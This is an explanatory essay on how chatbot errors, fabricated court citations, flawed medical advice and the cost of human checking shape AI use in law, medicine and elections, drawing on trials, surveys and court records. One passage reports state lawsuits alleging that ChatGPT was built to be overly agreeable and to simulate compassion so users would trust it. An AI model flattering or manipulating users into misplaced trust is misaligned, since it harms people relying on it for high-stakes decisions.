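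Easy checks also help only if someone does them. Scientific references are about as easy to look up as court cases, yet *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates, from an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Preprint moderators, journal staff and journal reviewers had caught only a fraction of these.

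When someone saves time by using a chatbot, the work of checking its output often falls on other people. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports an estimated 712 court decisions worldwide about hallucinated content, about 90% of them from 2025, when US federal courts were already short of judges. Opposing lawyers do some of the checking too. In a Los Angeles lawsuit, a former homeowner's lawyers found invented cases in filings by lawyers for the insurer State Farm, who then admitted that AI had generated them (LAist, *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, 2026). Someone who can leave the checking to others may find a chatbot worth using even at an error rate that makes people worse off overall.

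### When experts disagree about the answer

Checking an answer requires something to compare it with, and unsettled questions, such as those about the minimum wage, have no agreed answer. An economist could catch an invented study or a misquoted estimate, but might weigh the two sides differently from another economist.

Disagreement between experts limits how well anyone can check. Suppose one expert considers a set of answers wrong, and an equally qualified expert accepts one in ten of them. By the first expert's standard, the second can catch at most 90% of the errors, while the paralegal needed to catch over 98% at an error rate of 5%. More careful checking would not close the gap, because neither expert is being careless.

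Medicine has the same difficulty. For a trial of chatbots as medical assistants, three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on what the patient should do. That was a sensible way to build a test, but it excluded the cases doctors disagree about, which real patients also have.

Some errors are visible only when someone compares many answers. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters* describes tests by the Dutch data protection authority, which found that chatbots giving voting advice ignored the middle ground and presented an inaccurate, highly polarised political landscape. In a follow-up before the municipal elections in March, the chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. A voter who asks once and is recommended a national party cannot notice this pattern, and the recommendation might even be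 right for that voter.

### Patients using a chatbot

That medical trial is the best evidence on what happens when members of the public have to judge a model's advice for themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of the ten scenarios each. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally used at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge.

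| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which implies that the control group succeeded in somewhat under half of cases. The two groups were about equally good at choosing a course of action.

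The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, compared with 91% to 99% of cases when they were given the whole scenario. This was partly because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms.

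Participants then dropped many of the good suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. If they had picked at random from the suggestions, about 34% would have been relevant, so their judgement added very little. Users like these can't do the checking that high-stakes use requires.

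The models also made errors. Two participants described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model told a participant in a British study to call the Australian emergency number.

Bean and colleagues used models that are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions and make fewer mistakes, but the trial gives a reason to doubt that higher test scores would be enough. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while under 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than the human participants, and their results did not predict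 the participants' results well.

The participants were imagining an illness described on a page, so they couldn't report a symptom that the page left out or notice that they felt worse. Real patients might give fuller answers, but they might also be frightened.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

The consequences of an accepted error depend on who faces them. Lawyers remain responsible for what they file. Among the 50 database entries from the spring of 2026, 18 involved lawyers, and the database records a financial penalty for nine of them. The penalties ranged from $1,000 to $17,200, with a median of $2,500. None of the 28 people who represented themselves had to pay a penalty, and most received a warning. Some faced other consequences. An Iowa court, for example, treated one litigant's arguments as abandoned because no valid authority supported them.

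Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York courts show the same leniency towards people without lawyers. Lawyers occasionally have to pay very large sums. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that an Oregon lawyer was ordered to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, which may be a record.

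A median fine of $2,500 is a weak deterrent if detection is unlikely, although lawyers also risk embarrassment, referral to a disciplinary body and harm to their clients. People who can't afford a lawyer have even more reason to use a chatbot, because it saves them the price of legal help and the usual penalty is a warning.

Some professional duties have nothing to do with accuracy. In an assault case in England, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim's statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make the judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Even a model that made no factual errors would be unacceptable here, because the statement is supposed to be the victim's own.

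Liability ranks high among doctors' concerns about AI, and may matter to them even when a tool is rarely wrong. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked doctors to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. Clear liability rules had the highest average rank, and 31% of doctors ranked them first. Coverage under standard malpractice insurance was also among the leading conditions for adoption.

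On 14 October 2026, eight US state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under state consumer protection laws. Florida had sued in June. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa's complaint alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. The eight states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages, according to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026).

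OpenAI replied that it had built safeguards for children and would keep improving them, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. The lawsuits' allegations don't establish how often ChatGPT's medical advice is wrong. They also describe the opposite problem to the one in the fourth premise. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it. On their account, people relied on the chatbot for high-stakes questions because they trusted it too much.

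If the states win, developers would bear more of the cost of errors and might train models to decline more medical questions, including some the models would have answered correctly.

The EU's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers have to declare that level in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include AI that helps judges research the law and AI intended to influence how people vote, but a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely because someone asks it about an election. The duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

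"Appropriate" doesn't specify an error rate, and perhaps no single rate could be set, because the acceptable rate depends on how much harm an error does. A declared accuracy figure would still help a hospital or a court decide whether a model is accurate enough for its purposes. To measure accuracy on contested questions, the developer would first have to decide what counts as a correct answer.

### Use has grown despite the errors

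Doctors, lawyers and the public all use AI more than they did when its errors first made headlines. In the American Medical Association's early 2026 survey, 72% of US doctors used AI for at least one purpose in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives the 2026 figure as 81%, which includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The 2023 survey had no such category, so 72% is the fairer figure to compare with its 38%. The survey also now lists more kinds of use, which may account for a little of the growth.

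| Use of AI by US doctors | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts and visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Doctors have mostly adopted AI for work that they can review before it affects a patient, or where a mistake usually does little harm. Diagnosis, where an accepted error can do the most harm, is at the bottom of the table and has grown slowly. The break-even calculation predicts this pattern, so distrust isn't needed to explain it. Research summaries are a partial exception. Their use has tripled, even though a doctor who asks about the evidence for a disputed treatment is asking a contested question, and the answer may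 affect many patients.

In the courts, the best evidence comes from a Stanford study of complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes how hard it was to measure AI use in them. One AI detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints in Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database, most of which AI must have helped to write, since they cited cases that didn't exist. They then estimated how many complaints were closer to those filings than to complaints from before ChatGPT.

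By this method, the share of examined Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives a similar share for San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt collection cases. In Santa Clara, the share among complaints from people representing themselves rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. About a third of lawyers' complaints showed the same signs.

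The method could underestimate the true share, particularly among lawyers. People who submit invented citations may use AI more carelessly than others, and filings that a lawyer has edited thoroughly would look less like theirs.

More Americans are also going to court without a lawyer. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases, found that the share filed by people representing themselves rose from its long-standing level of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Chatbots are a plausible cause, though the timing alone can't prove it. Over 60% of US federal judges had also used AI at least once, according to Saxena (2026), in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, but that doesn't mean they rely on it to decide cases.

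People can lose their home or savings in a lawsuit, so drafting one is high-stakes work. AI drafting grew while invented citations and rising penalties were often in the news. If those errors lowered trust, they did not lower it enough to stop people from using AI to draft lawsuits.

In a Demos poll taken in the week before the elections of May 2026, 20% of British adults had used an AI chatbot or search service to find out about the elections, and 49% said they did not trust chatbots for this purpose, according to Local Government Lawyer. The published totals don't show how many people were in both groups, which we would need to know to test the fourth premise. If the groups don't overlap at all, distrust may be keeping about half the public from using chatbots for election information.

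### What doctors want before they use more

The American Medical Association also asked what would make doctors more likely to adopt AI tools. Of those surveyed, 88% said it was important that a trusted body had validated a tool's safety and effectiveness and continued to monitor it, and 86% wanted assurances about data privacy. Doctors also wanted malpractice cover, a way to report problems and software that works with their patient records. Recommendations from colleagues mattered less.

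Validation is the condition that most directly affects whether people trust the answers to be accurate. The other conditions would matter even if the answers were always right. Privacy concerns, for example, depend heavily on who supplies the tool: 71% of doctors were concerned about privacy when using AI from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools the institution provided.

The survey can't show which of these concerns keeps doctors from using AI. A majority rated 19 of the 21 conditions as important, so the ratings barely separate serious obstacles from minor preferences. The doctors were also asked what would help adoption, not why they had decided against a tool. Cost was not among the leading conditions, but many of these doctors work in hospitals or large groups, where someone else may pay for the software.

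The categories also overlap. A doctor who asks for clear liability rules is worried about errors, and may have an accurate idea of how rare they are. Errors can keep models out of high-stakes work by lowering trust, but also through the effort of checking and the fear of being blamed. To distinguish these effects, a survey could ask doctors to estimate a tool's error rate and then say whether they would use it if someone else accepted the liability.

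Doctors' views on patients' use of AI more clearly reflect how accurate they think it is. About two-thirds were comfortable with patients asking AI about medications and side effects, but 49% would never or rarely want patients to use it to interpret pathology results, and 46% said the same about radiology. Even so, 70% thought patients' use of general chatbots for health information was positive or made no difference.

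### The people and tools that models would replace

The break-even threshold of B/L holds only if the paralegal working alone makes no mistakes. If the paralegal is wrong in a share h of cases, and those errors cost just as much as the chatbot's, the threshold for unchecked use rises to h + B/L. Someone with an error rate of 3% should therefore accept a chatbot with an error rate of up to 3.2%. When people err often, the threshold depends much more on their own error rate than on the time saved.

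By this standard, the models did well in the medical trial when they worked alone. They named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, compared with fewer than half for the control group. They also chose the right course of action more often than people did, but they were still wrong in 44% of cases, which is too often to recommend them. Patients, however, have to describe their symptoms to the model and interpret its reply. When the trial included those steps, people using a chatbot were worse at identifying the illness than people using a search engine.

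Doctors have similar trouble combining AI advice with their own judgement. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another study, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and the AI alone again did better than they did.

These results complicate the case for human checking. The formula for the paralegal counts the errors a checker catches but not the correct answers the checker rejects. A doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis may harm the patient as much as one who accepts a wrong diagnosis. If a model is right more often than its checker, checking helps only when it is selective. However, both studies used cases with a known answer, and hospitals also need someone to examine the patient and take responsibility.

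Legal work lacks an equivalent comparison. Charlotin's database excludes fake citations that have nothing to do with AI, so it doesn't show how often lawyers misquoted or misused cases without a chatbot's help. Most people without a lawyer would otherwise search the internet or visit a library. Ho thinks AI could improve their complaints compared with having little access to legal knowledge. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who did not work on the study, points out that nobody has yet shown whether it helps them win.

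Search engines are the usual alternative to chatbots for public information, and which does better depends on the task. Search engines did better when people were trying to identify an illness, and worse in NPR's test of foreign propaganda, where the journalists judged the results themselves. Neither test followed people from a contested political question to an important decision, so we cannot tell from them which source would lead to fewer serious mistakes.
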